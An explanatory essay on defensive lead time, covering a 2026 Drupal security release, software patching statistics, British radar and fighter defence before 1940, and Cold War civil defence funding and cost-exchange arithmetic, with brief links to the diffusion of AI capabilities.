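# Defensive lead time: preparing for an offensive capability that is known to be coming

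## What lead time is and how to measure it

Defensive lead time is the time between when defenders learn that a new means of attack is coming and when attackers can use it. Military planners, health agencies, cryptographers and software maintainers have all had to work within such intervals, which have ranged from less than a week to decades. People who study advanced AI now ask how much lead time they will have before dangerous capabilities spread, and what they could usefully do with it.

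Organisations that build their websites on Drupal, which is free software, had a very short lead time in May 2026. On 18 May, Drupal's security team announced that it would release a fix for a serious flaw on 20 May between 17:00 and 21:00 UTC (Drupal, 2026). The team warned that "exploits" (working methods of attack through a flaw) "might be developed within hours or days". It would not describe the flaw until the release, so site owners had two days to prepare without knowing what the flaw was.

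The notice advised owners to use the two days to update to the latest routine version, so that ordinary upgrade problems would not interfere on the night of the release, and to keep the release window free. It advised those on old, unsupported versions to move to the last one for which the team was preparing an emergency patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw). California's cybersecurity centre passed on the warning under the title *Expected Rapid Exploitation of Drupal CMS* (Cal-CSIC, 2026).

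Drupal's fix appeared at 18:08 on 20 May, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). It closed an SQL injection hole that let anonymous visitors send their own commands to a site's database. Only sites running on the PostgreSQL database system were affected. That evening Drupal still rated exploitation as "Theoretical". Within hours, people were sharing the changed lines of code on social media, according to the security company Tenable (2026). At 04:30 UTC on 22 May, Drupal raised the risk score because exploit attempts had begun. The network company F5 (2026) found no attempts in its sensor records before the release, and the first ones on 22 May. By then, The Hacker News (2026) reported, the security firm Imperva had counted over 15,000 attempts on almost 6,000 sites in 65 countries, most of them probing for vulnerable sites.

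An owner who installed the fix on the evening of 20 May did so more than a day before the first detected attempts. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommended that federal agencies install it by 27 May. An agency that had the same warning but took until that date was exposed for about five days.

### The terms and the order of events

An offensive capability is any means of causing harm, such as a weapon, a pathogen, a software exploit or a machine that breaks codes. *Lead time* is the interval defined above. *Preparation time* is how long defenders need to design a defence, produce it and get it into use among the people at risk. The definition includes getting the defence into use because people often leave that step out. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, says in its guide for vendors that "systems are not secure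 until those patches are deployed".

*Margin* is lead time minus preparation time. If it is negative, the defence arrives late. Mosca's inequality, the usual test for when to replace encryption, also subtracts the number of years the data must stay secret. *Delay* means a deliberate act, such as secrecy or a restricted release, that lengthens the lead time. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first holder to many others.

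A capability usually passes through four events. The first sign may be an intelligence report, a laboratory result or a vendor's notice. The first demonstration comes when somebody, friend or enemy, shows that the capability works. First hostile use follows, and then wide availability, when people without unusual skill or money can get the capability. Diffusion is the period leading up to wide availability. In AI policy, the time from first demonstration to wide availability is called the adaptation buffer, a term from the policy researcher Helen Toner.

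Lead time starts at the first sign of the coming capability, provided that defenders notice and believe it. It ends when attackers become able to use the capability, which defenders rarely see happen. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* tracks six events in the life of a software flaw: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is in place, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and somebody observes attacks. It leaves out the creation of the exploit, because outsiders can almost never see this and have to infer it from a published exploit or an attack. First hostile use therefore stands in for the end of the lead time, so the true lead time is at most as long as the measured one.

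The four events do not always come in order. Attackers sometimes find a software flaw before anyone else, so the first sign defenders get is the attack. Security people call such a flaw a zero-day, meaning that no fix exists when attackers can first use it. CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* sets out 12 preferred orderings of six events. It rates a history as very desirable if the fix is in place before attacks begin or an exploit becomes public, and as quite bad if attacks come before the vendor knows about the flaw. Ordering events is less precise than counting days, but it works even when nobody recorded the dates.

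Wide availability is worth separating from first hostile use because a defence that misses the first use may still arrive in time to prevent most of the harm. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) followed three software flaws and found systems still open to attack long after fixes existed. According to a University of Maryland page on the project, scripting the attack so that others could run it appeared to drive the intrusions, rather than disclosure of the flaw. Three flaws from the 1990s are a small sample, so the pattern may not be general.

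Lead time also differs from one party to another. Drupal's security team knew about the flaw before 18 May, since it had a fix ready to schedule, but site owners' lead time started with the notice.

### A worked example

Suppose defenders learn of a new weapon 12 months before an enemy can use it. The counter takes 3 months to design, 5 to produce and 9 to install everywhere it is needed. If the stages run one after another, they take 17 months, so the margin is 12 − 17 = −5 months.

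Stages can overlap, however. Installers can begin when the first batches leave the factory, say a month into production. The factory can also start before the design is final, at the risk of having to scrap what it made. The table gives the result for several schedules, assuming installation goes at an even pace.

| Schedule | Installation runs | Margin | Share protected at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
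| Each stage waits for the one before it | month 8 to month 17 | −5 months | 44% |
| Installation starts one month into production | month 4 to month 13 | −1 month | 89% |
| Production also starts two months before the design is final | month 3 to month 12 | 0 | 100% |
| Installation starts one month into production and takes 6 months instead of 9 | month 4 to month 10 | +2 months | 100% |

Nearly all the gain from overlapping comes from starting installation early. Starting the factory before the design is final saves one more month and puts money at risk. More overlap cannot shorten the job further, because installation cannot begin until there is a design to install. The whole job therefore takes at least 12 months (3 for design and 9 for installation), however fast the factory runs. Only faster installation can increase the margin further, and defenders can often arrange that by finding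 out during the design months where the units have to go and who will fit them.

The last column matters as much as the margin, because whether the margin is −5 months or −1, some people have protection on the day and others don't. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) found a similar gap between timing and protection in data on software attacks. They tested coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it later. It was effective 56 percent of the time when judged by CERT/CC's order of events, but it prevented exploit traffic about 95 percent of the time when they looked at what reached individual machines. Plausibly, a few early attacks are enough to put the events for a flaw out of order, while most of the traffic arrives after the fix is in place.

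Software security also has regularly updated statistics that approximate lead time and preparation time. Google's incident-response firm Mandiant tracks the mean time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw. This was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, which means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch was released. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, as cited by the blog Hive Security (2026), gives a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers are known to be using, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited ones, down from 38 percent. Tenable, which contributed data to Verizon's report, gives the same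 11-day increase in patching time.

The two series support the conclusion that, over the past year or more, attackers have been starting earlier and defenders finishing later. But subtracting one figure from the other, which gives −50 days, does not produce a valid margin. Mandiant measures from the patch's release, whereas a vendor's lead time starts when the vendor learns of the flaw, often much earlier. Mandiant's average also covers only exploited flaws, so it leaves out every flaw that defenders closed in time. Finally, one figure is a mean and the other a median, and they cover different sets of flaws.

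### How the cases differ

Defenders who know the date can plan backwards from it. OpenSSL is a library that encrypts a large part of the world's web traffic. After a flaw called Heartbleed caught many organisations by surprise, the project began announcing security updates about a week ahead, as Ullrich (2022) recalls in *Upcoming Critical OpenSSL Vulnerability*. On 25 October 2022 it announced a critical fix for 1 November. The US health department (HHS, 2022) passed on the release window, 13:00 to 17:00 UTC, and noted that no technical details were available yet. The Dutch cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, advised organisations to spend the week listing which of their software contained OpenSSL, and its *Vulnerability in OpenSSL* (2022) points to a shared public list for the purpose. This is the advance work on installation from the worked example. Security specialists disagreed about whether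 such notice was wise, since attackers can read it too. Eugene Rojavski of the security firm Checkmarx told SC Media that for software this widespread it "should do more good than damage".

Most threats have no known date, so planners assume how much warning they will get. Australia's defence planners long assumed that they would have ten years' warning of any major conventional attack. In July 2020 the defence minister told a Canberra think tank that this was "no longer valid" (Australian Department of Defence, 2020). The department's *Factsheet Strategic Update* (2020) still described high-intensity war in the region as remote, though less so than before. The change affected spending, because a country that expects ten years' notice can put off buying equipment until it sees signs of trouble. *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* (Perth USAsia Centre, 2026) traces the same conclusion through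 the strategic review of 2023 and the strategy of 2024.

When the date of the capability's arrival is unknown, the margin becomes the probability that defenders will be ready in time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of decisions to release or withhold AI models, gives an example in which selected defenders get a year's head start with a new model. They need two years on average to turn it into working protection, while adversaries need three months on average to find an equivalent elsewhere. The defenders have about an 11 percent chance of finishing first, and an endless head start would barely raise that chance, to one in nine. The figures are invented for illustration, but they show how a year's head start can give defenders almost no usable time.

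Cases also differ in whether defenders face one known threat or a whole class of unknown ones. Drupal's flaw was specific, and the security team had already designed the fix, even though site owners could not see the flaw. With a class, such as viruses that have not yet emerged, nobody can finish a design until a member of the class appears. Until then, defenders can make preparations that would help against any member, such as building factories, training people, stocking inventories and keeping systems up to date. Future AI capabilities sit somewhere in between. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) lists kinds of danger, including the exploitation of software flaws and the design of biological weapons, and predicts that they will appear first in models trained by the developers who spend most on computing, then spread as training gets cheaper. Defenders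 can use that forecast to decide where to look, but not to determine exactly what they will find or when.

Even a positive margin can run out if the attacker adapts. Unlike floods, people who mean harm study defences, so a defence that works on the first day may stop working. Commey points to cheap drones in Ukraine, which widened access to reconnaissance and precision strikes for a defender facing a larger opponent. Once both sides had them, the early advantage eroded and the defending side had to spend heavily on countermeasures. In software, the defence itself can help the attacker, because anyone who compares Drupal's code before and after the fix can see where the hole was. Tenable adds that AI tools for analysing code now shorten the step from there to an attack. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), attackers may also hold back some stages of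 an attack so that defenders don't learn their methods early.

### Delay and what the time is worth

Prevention and delay are different aims, though the same act, such as keeping a design secret, can serve either. The goal of prevention is to keep a capability from ever reaching attackers, so every year without it is a success. Someone who seeks delay expects the capability to arrive anyway and values each year only for what defenders get done in it.

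The slowest schedule in the worked example has each stage wait for the one before. On that schedule, each month that someone delays the weapon lets the installers protect another ninth of the places at risk. After five months of delay, all of those places are protected, so a sixth month adds nothing, at least for this defence against this weapon. If the installers have not started, the first month adds nothing either.

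Defenders may not be the main beneficiaries of the extra time, because attackers can use the same months and may use them faster. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) describes attackers quickly taking up newly discovered flaws while defenders wait for patches to be deployed, and it expects defenders with few resources to gain little from AI in the short term. Commey goes further, arguing that a restriction delays only those who have no other route to the capability. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal a restricted AI model, copy its abilities through ordinary paid access or use a foreign equivalent, while the maintainer of a small software project can do none of these and has to wait. The delay then falls mainly on defenders. Commey does not conclude that release is therefore better, because which group moves faster determines only who gains the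 advantage in access while the restriction lasts. Whether the restriction does more good than harm also depends on factors such as how many casual attackers a release would arm, how many defenders it would reach and how much lasting damage it could do, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

Whoever holds a capability first can use it to build defences before it spreads, a possibility that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* raises for the largest AI developers. Attackers also need time to prepare, including for reconnaissance, which helps explain why states establish access to other countries' critical infrastructure during peacetime. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* reports a suggestion that Russia's cyber operations in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine were limited because the attackers had too little time to prepare.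 If that is right, a few more months before the invasion would have helped them too.

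## British air defence before the Second World War, 1932 to 1940

Britain had almost eight years between a famous public warning about bombing and the German air offensive of 1940. On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombs, and that "the bomber will always get through". Baldwin had twice been Prime Minister but was then Lord President of the Council, a Cabinet post with no major duties, according to the history blog Airminded.

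In his speech *A Fear for the Future* (1932), Baldwin based his argument on the volume of air that defenders would have to search. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town would have to search sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles. In cloud or fog, they would need an impossible number of fighters to have much chance of finding a bomber. Baldwin concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's civilians faster than the enemy could kill Britain's.

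Baldwin was right, given the equipment of 1932. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence, explains that in 1918 commanders could send fighters up as raiders crossed the coast and still hope to catch them before they reached London. Bombers had since doubled their speed, so commanders now had to order fighters up while the raiders were still some miles out to sea, where nobody could detect them. The Air Ministry tried concrete "acoustic mirrors" to pick up engine noise, including one 200 feet long at Hythe in Kent, with disappointing results. Researchers also considered detecting the heat of the engines or the electrical effects of their ignition, but found serious defects in every method. Without early warning, fighters would have to patrol constantly, which would soon wear the squadrons out. Baldwin's mistake was to assume that early warning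 would always be impossible.

### Slow preparation, mostly of bombers

Few people in government had expected to need an answer soon. As late as June 1931 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on strategy, reaffirmed its assumption that there would be no major war for ten years. Australian planners later counted on the same ten years' warning. The Government dropped the assumption in 1932, after Japan attacked Shanghai, but put off rearming while a disarmament conference met in Geneva.

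In February 1934 a committee of senior officers and officials named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy". The General Staff thought Germany might be ready for war by 1938 or 1939, which gave Britain four or five years to prepare. The forecast proved accurate. Much of the preparation was bound to take that long. The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935) lists training people, acquiring land for aerodromes and constructing buildings as tasks that each needed some years.

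Ministers at first relied mainly on deterrence. The expansion plans of 1934 and 1935, the second larger than the first, put most of the money into first-line aircraft and little into reserves. The 1935 plan called for 70 bomber squadrons and 35 fighter squadrons at home, in line with Baldwin's view that safety lay in attack. But three-sevenths of the bomber force would be light aircraft that could not reach worthwhile targets in Germany unless they flew from the Continent. *Disarmament and Rearmament* remarks that the Government "seemed to have frightened no one but themselves and some of their compatriots", and Germany did not slow its rearmament.

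### From the Daventry test to Chain Home

The solution to the warning problem came out of an inquiry into using radio waves as a weapon. In January 1935 H. E. Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, asked Robert Watson-Watt of the National Physical Laboratory whether radio waves could damage an approaching aircraft or harm its crew, like the "death ray" of popular fiction. Watson-Watt answered that they could not, but might reveal the aircraft's position. He was already measuring the height of the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, by sending up radio pulses and timing the echoes. A radio wave travels about 186 miles in a thousandth of a second, so an echo that takes that long to return comes from something 93 miles away.

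Wimperis had proposed that Henry Tizard, chairman of the Aeronautical Research Committee, lead a committee of scientists to study air defence. The Tizard committee first met on 28 January and took up Watson-Watt's idea. Hugh Dowding, the air marshal in charge of research and development, wanted evidence that an aircraft would return a usable echo before he sought money for the idea.

Watson-Watt's team ran the test on 26 February. They had no pulse transmitter, so they used the continuous beam of the Daventry radio station and set up an improvised receiver about six miles away at Weedon. A Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam at 6,000 feet, though not along the planned line. One run was disappointing, but the other three produced clear echoes at up to eight miles.

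The test showed only that aircraft reflected enough radio energy to detect, which was all Dowding had asked. He obtained more money than the scientists had first proposed, and they set up an experimental station at Orfordness on the Suffolk coast. By July they could easily detect an aircraft at 25 miles, and practised observers could see echoes at 35 or 40. Before the end of 1935 the Government approved five stations around the Thames Estuary, the first part of a chain of about twenty from the Tyne to Southampton that became Chain Home.

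The radar stations had masts about 250 feet tall on high ground by the sea. The Air Ministry could not hide the stations, so it gave them the misleading name of Radio Direction Finding stations. Builders were supposed to finish the first five within six months, but the masts went up slowly, and the Air Ministry had to postpone the large exercises it had planned for the autumn of 1936.

### Why radar was not enough

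Dowding, who had funded the radar experiments, became the first head of the new Fighter Command on 14 July 1936 and now had to put radar to use. A bomber flying at 240 miles an hour covers 40 miles in ten minutes. In that time someone had to interpret the echo, decide whether it was a raid, choose a squadron, get it into the air and tell the pilots where to go. Early trials showed that information could be out of date before it reached the fighters.

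The system that Dowding built to deal with this worked in stages:

1. Radar stations telephoned their readings to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters at Stanmore, north-west of London. Staff there compared overlapping reports from neighbouring stations and corrected them.
2. The Chain Home aerials faced the sea, so the Observer Corps, a network of volunteers on the ground, followed raiders once they had crossed the coast.
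3. Operations rooms received the combined picture over dedicated telephone lines, and controllers directed the fighters to the raid by radio. Guns and searchlights worked from the same picture.

Fighters could therefore wait on the ground until a raid was coming, instead of flying constant patrols. Much of the organisation, including the Observer Corps and the plan for zones of fighters, guns and searchlights around London, already existed when Watson-Watt suggested radar. Radar supplied the early warning that the plan had lacked. The historian David Jordan argues in the RAF's *Air Power Review* that the RAF developed air defence steadily between the wars, and that the victory of 1940 rested on this long effort.

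By 1937 radar was giving early warning, but the biplane fighters then in service were too slow to catch modern bombers, according to the Canadian government's official history of the wartime air force. The history also includes the judgement that British ministers who wanted more fighters argued from money and politics, and did not cite radar or the new fighter types in Cabinet. If so, the British government arrived at the right mixture of weapons partly by chance.

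Germany offers a rough check on how much the organisation mattered, because it had radar too. Its Freya early-warning radar was in the field by September 1938 and had a range of about 75 miles. The Churchill journal Finest Hour (2004) therefore exaggerates when it says that the Nazis saw radar as a reconnaissance device and left it to their navy, where it "languished". But in mid-1940 it was the RAF that had built radar into a national system of air defence.

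### What Fighter Command had, and when

The table's figures for 1938 and 1939 come from *The Eve of the War*, the official history's chapter on the last months of peace. "Modern" means Hurricanes and Spitfires, the fast single-seat fighters with eight guns.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 | July 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter squadrons | 29 | 39 | 52 |
| Squadrons with modern fighters | 5 | 26 | 44 |
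| Share modern | 17% | 67% | 85% |
| Chain Home | partial cover, the Wash to Dungeness | 20 stations working, with imperfect equipment | chain of 20 complete |

Even the five modern squadrons of 1938 could not fight at the height Baldwin had described, because their guns did not yet work above 15,000 feet. Fighter Command had no stored reserves of aircraft, and London had only 142 of its planned 450 barrage balloons. Crossland, in *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis*, quotes a report from that month in which the Air Ministry described readiness in home defence as "not at a high level".

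Accounts differ on the state of British radar in September 1938. Britain had eleven sites by one count, but Air Marshal Robert Saundby, a wartime deputy head of Bomber Command, said in 1953 that not one station worked. The partial cover described in the official history is probably the best guide to what Fighter Command could use.

### Did the Munich agreement buy useful time?

In September 1938 Germany threatened to go to war for the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, and at Munich Britain and France agreed to let Germany have them. War still began eleven months later. Defenders of the agreement have long said that it gave Britain a breathing space, and the table is their main evidence. Saundby made this argument in a statement reported in NZPA's *Britain's 1939 Defences*, but he exaggerated the improvement. He credited Britain with two or three squadrons of Hurricanes in 1938,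 when it had five, and with up-to-date fighters in every squadron by May 1940, when some still flew converted Blenheim bombers.

The gain was real even on the official figures. Dowding later recalled that factories were producing about two Hurricanes and two Spitfires a day at the start of the war. At that rate, a month's delay meant about 120 more aircraft, enough to equip seven squadrons of sixteen before allowing for reserves or losses. Some of the improvement came from the scare itself rather than the extra months. The emergency deployment exposed faults that exercises had missed, and afterwards the Air Ministry gave priority to fighters and set up repair depots and training units. By early 1939, output of Hurricanes and Spitfires was about a quarter above forecast.

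Germany gained most on land. The Munich agreement removed some thirty Czech divisions from the forces that might have opposed Germany. British officers had tentatively planned to send two divisions to France before the agreement, and by the spring of 1939 they planned to send four. The Government introduced conscription and decided to double the Territorial Army, its part-time reserve, from twelve divisions to twenty-four only after German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. Almost half the breathing space had therefore passed before the army began large-scale expansion.

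In the air the German gain looks smaller. In late September 1938 the Luftwaffe had 1,128 bombers, 226 dive-bombers and 773 fighters. Of its 1,171 bomber crews, 427 were only partly trained, so Germany could also use a year of peace. By 20 July 1940 it had about 1,480 bombers and dive-bombers and 980 fighters in position to attack Britain. The later count leaves out aircraft stationed elsewhere and comes after the losses of that spring, so it understates German growth. Even so, it shows no increase comparable to Britain's rise from 5 to 44 modern fighter squadrons. The delay was well timed for Britain, which had been about to bring its new aircraft and radar into service.

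But comparing September 1938 with July 1940 overstates what the Munich agreement gained, because Britain's lead time did not end when war was declared. Dowding, in his official despatch in The London Gazette (1946), found it hard to fix when the Battle of Britain began, but saw grounds for 8 August 1940, the date of the first attack in force on targets on land. By then German aircraft were flying from airfields across the Channel, which Germany had won by defeating France. If war had broken out in October 1938 and a major air attack had followed after the same interval of about eleven months, the attack would have come in September 1939, when Britain had 26 modern squadrons and a working radar chain. This is guesswork, since war might have sped up production or disrupted it, and nobody knows whether Germany could have beaten France as quickly with a Czech army behind it. British planners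 in 1938 feared a "knock-out blow" from the air in the first days of a war, but according to *Disarmament and Rearmament* that idea was based more on speculation than on evidence of German intentions.

Historians and political scientists also disagree about whether Britain's leaders meant to buy time. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that they did. In their account, the Government understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent a war. It believed that the balance had shifted towards Germany by 1936 and that rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) challenged the article in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the same journal. *When states appease* (2014) argues instead that the Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, had strong electoral and party reasons to spend at home and used appeasement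 to reconcile them with the demand for security.

The spending record partly fits each account. The switch to fighters in autumn 1938 is consistent with a government buying time, since the Air Ministry wanted a force ready by spring and strong reserves a year later. But a government with that plan would hardly have waited until March 1939 to build up the army. John Maynard Keynes saw no plan in March 1938, when he complained that the country would "rearm a little more, grovel a little more" and wait. Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026), which quotes him, argues that the cautious approach concentrated effort on air defence and avoided an economic crash, but left Britain vulnerable in 1940.

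### How close it was

Germany's conquest of France upset Britain's plans for air defence, which assumed an enemy flying from Germany or perhaps the Low Countries. At the beginning of June 1940 only one fighter squadron was based west of Middle Wallop in Hampshire. The RAF had already approved schemes to extend the system westward, and within two months it had seven squadrons there.

Dowding thought he had had little to spare. In his despatch in The London Gazette he rejected a popular account that British strength was greater at the end of the battle than at the beginning, and called the situation "critical in the extreme". Fighter Command was short of pilots. The supply of aircraft was holding up, with 546 Hurricanes and Spitfires ready for combat in squadrons on 1 July and 558 on 1 August. But the command had to take pilots from Bomber Command, Coastal Command and the navy and send them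 into battle after hasty preparation, and most of its squadrons had declined to the level of training units, fit only to attack unescorted bombers. Fighter Command had opened the first of its own units for preparing new pilots for combat in the spring of 1939, more than four years after the Daventry test.

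## Cold War civil defence and the argument that it was futile

In 1940 Fighter Command could let some bombers through on every raid and still win, because each bomber carried at most a few tons of explosive. That kind of defence was not enough against atomic bombs, since a single aircraft that got through could destroy a city. The alternative was civil defence, which uses shelters, evacuation and warnings to protect people from the bombs that get through. For more than thirty years American officials asked Congress to fund it and got little, partly because many people thought it futile.

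In January 1948 the Finletter Commission, which advised President Truman on air policy, predicted that the Soviet Union could not produce an atomic bomb before 1953. The Soviet Union exploded one in August 1949, so the expected lead time of at least five years had shrunk to nineteen months. According to *American Civil Defense 1945–1984* (Blanchard, 1986), a history written for the government's emergency agency FEMA, Truman had left civil defence to states and cities. He set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) only after China entered the Korean War in November 1950, when officials feared that Korea might be a diversion before a Soviet attack on Europe or even the United States.

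The FCDA's first budget request, in March 1951, was for $403 million, the first part of a programme of about $3 billion. The request included about $250 million to find, improve and build shelters in the cities most likely to be targets. Congress approved $31.75 million. The front in Korea had steadied and fear had faded, but the agency also argued its case badly. An official said it had chosen the $250 million figure because it seemed a good first start, and nobody could say how many lives the money would save. The agency's director, Millard Caldwell, had also guessed that complete protection would cost $300 billion. Opponents in Congress later treated that guess as the price of a merely adequate system, which made a few million dollars look pointless. Truman asked for more than $1.5 billion over three years, and Congress granted about $50 million a year.

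### The hydrogen bomb and fallout

The FCDA had planned its shelters for fission bombs like the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The area that a bomb flattens grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its explosive yield. A hydrogen bomb of ten megatons (equal to ten million tons of TNT) has more than 600 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and flattens about 75 times the area. After the Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen weapon in 1953, the FCDA's new director, Val Peterson, decided that the cities were doomed and switched from shelters to evacuation.

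The evacuation policy had only just become public when the American "Bravo" test of March 1954 undermined it. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil and mixes it with radioactive debris, which drifts downwind and settles as fallout. Planners had thought of fallout as a minor danger, limited to the area near the explosion. Bravo showed that it could kill over thousands of square miles, so people who left a city to escape the blast might die in the open country. The Eisenhower administration still kept evacuation as its policy through 1954 and 1955. Under one plan, evacuees would have sheltered in trenches along the highways, covered with tarpaper to keep out fallout.

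If Congress had funded the shelters proposed in 1951, the hydrogen bomb would probably have made many of them useless within three years, because they would have stood in the cities that Peterson gave up. Fallout shelters would have stayed useful for longer. A bigger bomb spreads fallout further, but thick walls and a roof still keep most of the radiation out.

Britain had less room for evacuation. In 1955, at ministers' request, a group of officials under William Strath, a senior civil servant, studied an attack with ten hydrogen bombs of ten megatons each, aimed mainly at large cities. Hall (2026), in *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation*, reports their estimate that an attack without warning would leave 12 million people dead and 4 million seriously injured or disabled, which the writer P. D. Smith points out was a third of the population. The methods of 1940 would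 have achieved little against destruction on this scale. Rescue parties and fire engines can help a city in which some streets are burning, but Strath's group expected survivors to face fallout as well as ruins, and rescuers who went out into it would have become casualties themselves.

Norman Brook, who chaired the Home Defence Committee, wrote in *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb* (25 March 1955) that the committee and the heads of the departments concerned endorsed Strath's report "in substance". The government gave the public a milder version. R. A. Butler, the Home Secretary, told Parliament in 1958 that the government had published its preliminary conclusions in its 1955 defence statement and later findings in a pamphlet (Hansard, 1958). Strath's report stayed secret until 2002. Britain never built public shelters for its population.

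### What presidents asked for and what Congress paid

By 1957 the FCDA had changed its mind again and proposed a shelter system costing $32 billion. Eisenhower gave the proposal to a panel under H. Rowan Gaither, which reported on 7 November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The Gaither report gave its highest priority to missiles, bombers and warning systems. It also recommended spending $25 billion over several years on fallout shelters, which it expected to "save nearly half the casualties" in a nuclear war. War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, puts $25 billion at $229 billion in 2020 money.

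Eisenhower refused to fund the shelters because he wanted balanced budgets and was trying to ease tension with the Soviet Union. Leo Hoegh, then head of the FCDA, argued for them at the National Security Council in 1958, comparing their $22.5 billion cost with the $40 billion the country spent each year on its armed forces, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*. The resulting national plan told states and towns to create the shelters themselves, with advice from Washington.

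President Kennedy came closest to building a real programme. In May 1961 he told Congress that civil defence could not deter an attack, but was worth having as insurance against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident. During the Berlin crisis that summer, Congress met a civil defence funding request in full for the first time since 1945. The new Office of Civil Defense looked for basements and other protected spaces in existing buildings, marked them and stocked them with food and water. By Kennedy's death in November 1963 it had found 110 million shelter places, more than twice as many as it had expected, and stocked 14 million.

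Support fell as the crisis passed. It rose briefly after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and in September 1963 the House of Representatives approved subsidies for hospitals, schools and similar institutions that built shelters. But Albert Thomas, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled the funding, announced, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period." In March 1964 a Senate subcommittee shelved the subsidy bill because President Johnson's White House would not confirm that it wanted the bill passed.

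| Budget or plan | Sum sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First FCDA budget, 1951 | $403 million | $31.75 million |
| Gaither report, 1957 | $25 billion over several years | Eisenhower declined to propose it |
| Kennedy's supplementary request, 1961 | $207.6 million | $207.6 million |
| Kennedy's request of 1962 | $695 million | about half the 1961 sum |
| Johnson's first full request, 1964 | $358 million | $105.2 million |
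| Fiscal year 1977, under President Ford | $76 million (the Pentagon had wanted $124 million) | $87 million |
| Fiscal year 1983, under President Reagan | $252 million | $147.8 million |

Under President Nixon the civil defence budget stood at about $80 million a year while inflation reduced its value, and the stocking of shelters stopped. Officials returned to evacuation under a new name, crisis relocation, which meant moving people out of the cities during a period of grave tension, before any attack. In 1975 James Schlesinger, the Defense Secretary, directed the federal civil defence agency to start the programme. A group of state directors agreed to it, and federally funded planners were at work in nearly all states by 1977. In 1978 President Carter made relocation part of national policy, though his civil defence budget for 1980 was the lowest ever after inflation. Reagan wanted to finish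 the work by 1989 through a seven-year programme of about $4.2 billion. The House Appropriations Committee replied that it wanted more civil defence but said that it "does not believe that the 'crisis relocation' plan will work."

Crisis relocation was cheap because it left nearly all the preparation until the last days before an attack. In a 1966 letter to President Johnson, a group of former officials and scientists had already called reliance on stepped-up preparations once a threat appeared "a dangerous illusion". One signatory was Herman Kahn, a strategist associated with the case for shelters.

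### The cost-exchange ratio

Critics argued that an attacker could add warheads until the shelters no longer mattered. One way to test this is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount an attacker must spend to cancel each dollar the defender spends. The defender can stay ahead of an equally rich attacker if the ratio is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

*Damage Limiting* (1964), a Pentagon study from the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, estimated what a Soviet attack might do in 1970. It assumed that the United States would have 210 million people and that the Soviet Union would drop 5,000 megatons on military sites and fire five-megaton missiles at cities, choosing the targets that destroyed the most industry per missile. With no civil defence, half the population would survive an attack with 100 working missiles. If the United States first spent $5.8 billion on fallout shelters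 for everyone, the attacker would need 450 for the same result.

The attacker therefore has to buy 350 more missiles. The analysts priced each working missile at $25 million, so the extra missiles cost $8.75 billion, about 1.5 times the $5.8 billion spent on shelters. The analysts then added missile and bomber defences to the shelters, around a growing number of urban areas. The table applies the same arithmetic to each step.

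| Defence | Total cost | Missiles needed to leave half alive | Attacker's extra cost per extra defence dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | – |
| Fallout shelters for everyone | $5.8 billion | 450 | $1.51 |
| Shelters, and 15 areas defended | $15.1 billion | 620 | $0.46 |
| Shelters, and 30 areas defended | $23.2 billion | 770 | $0.46 |
| Shelters, and 60 areas defended | $35.9 billion | 830 | $0.12 |

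Fallout shelters favour the defender, but every measure after them in the table favours the attacker. The bottom row is somewhat unfair to missile defence, because the analysts designed that system for an attack by 400 missiles. Shelters don't protect factories, so an attack of that size would leave 37 percent of American industry standing with or without them.

A poor ratio matters only if the attacker responds. There was reason to expect the Soviet Union to respond to American defences, because the United States planned to respond to Soviet ones. Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, built US forces around "assured destruction", which he described in a draft memorandum to President Johnson as the certain ability to destroy Soviet society even after a surprise attack. A government with that aim has to add missiles whenever its opponent's defences improve. *A Summary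 Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), the Pentagon's sequel to *Damage Limiting*, found that about 70 cents' worth of new submarine missiles would cancel each extra dollar of Soviet missile defence.

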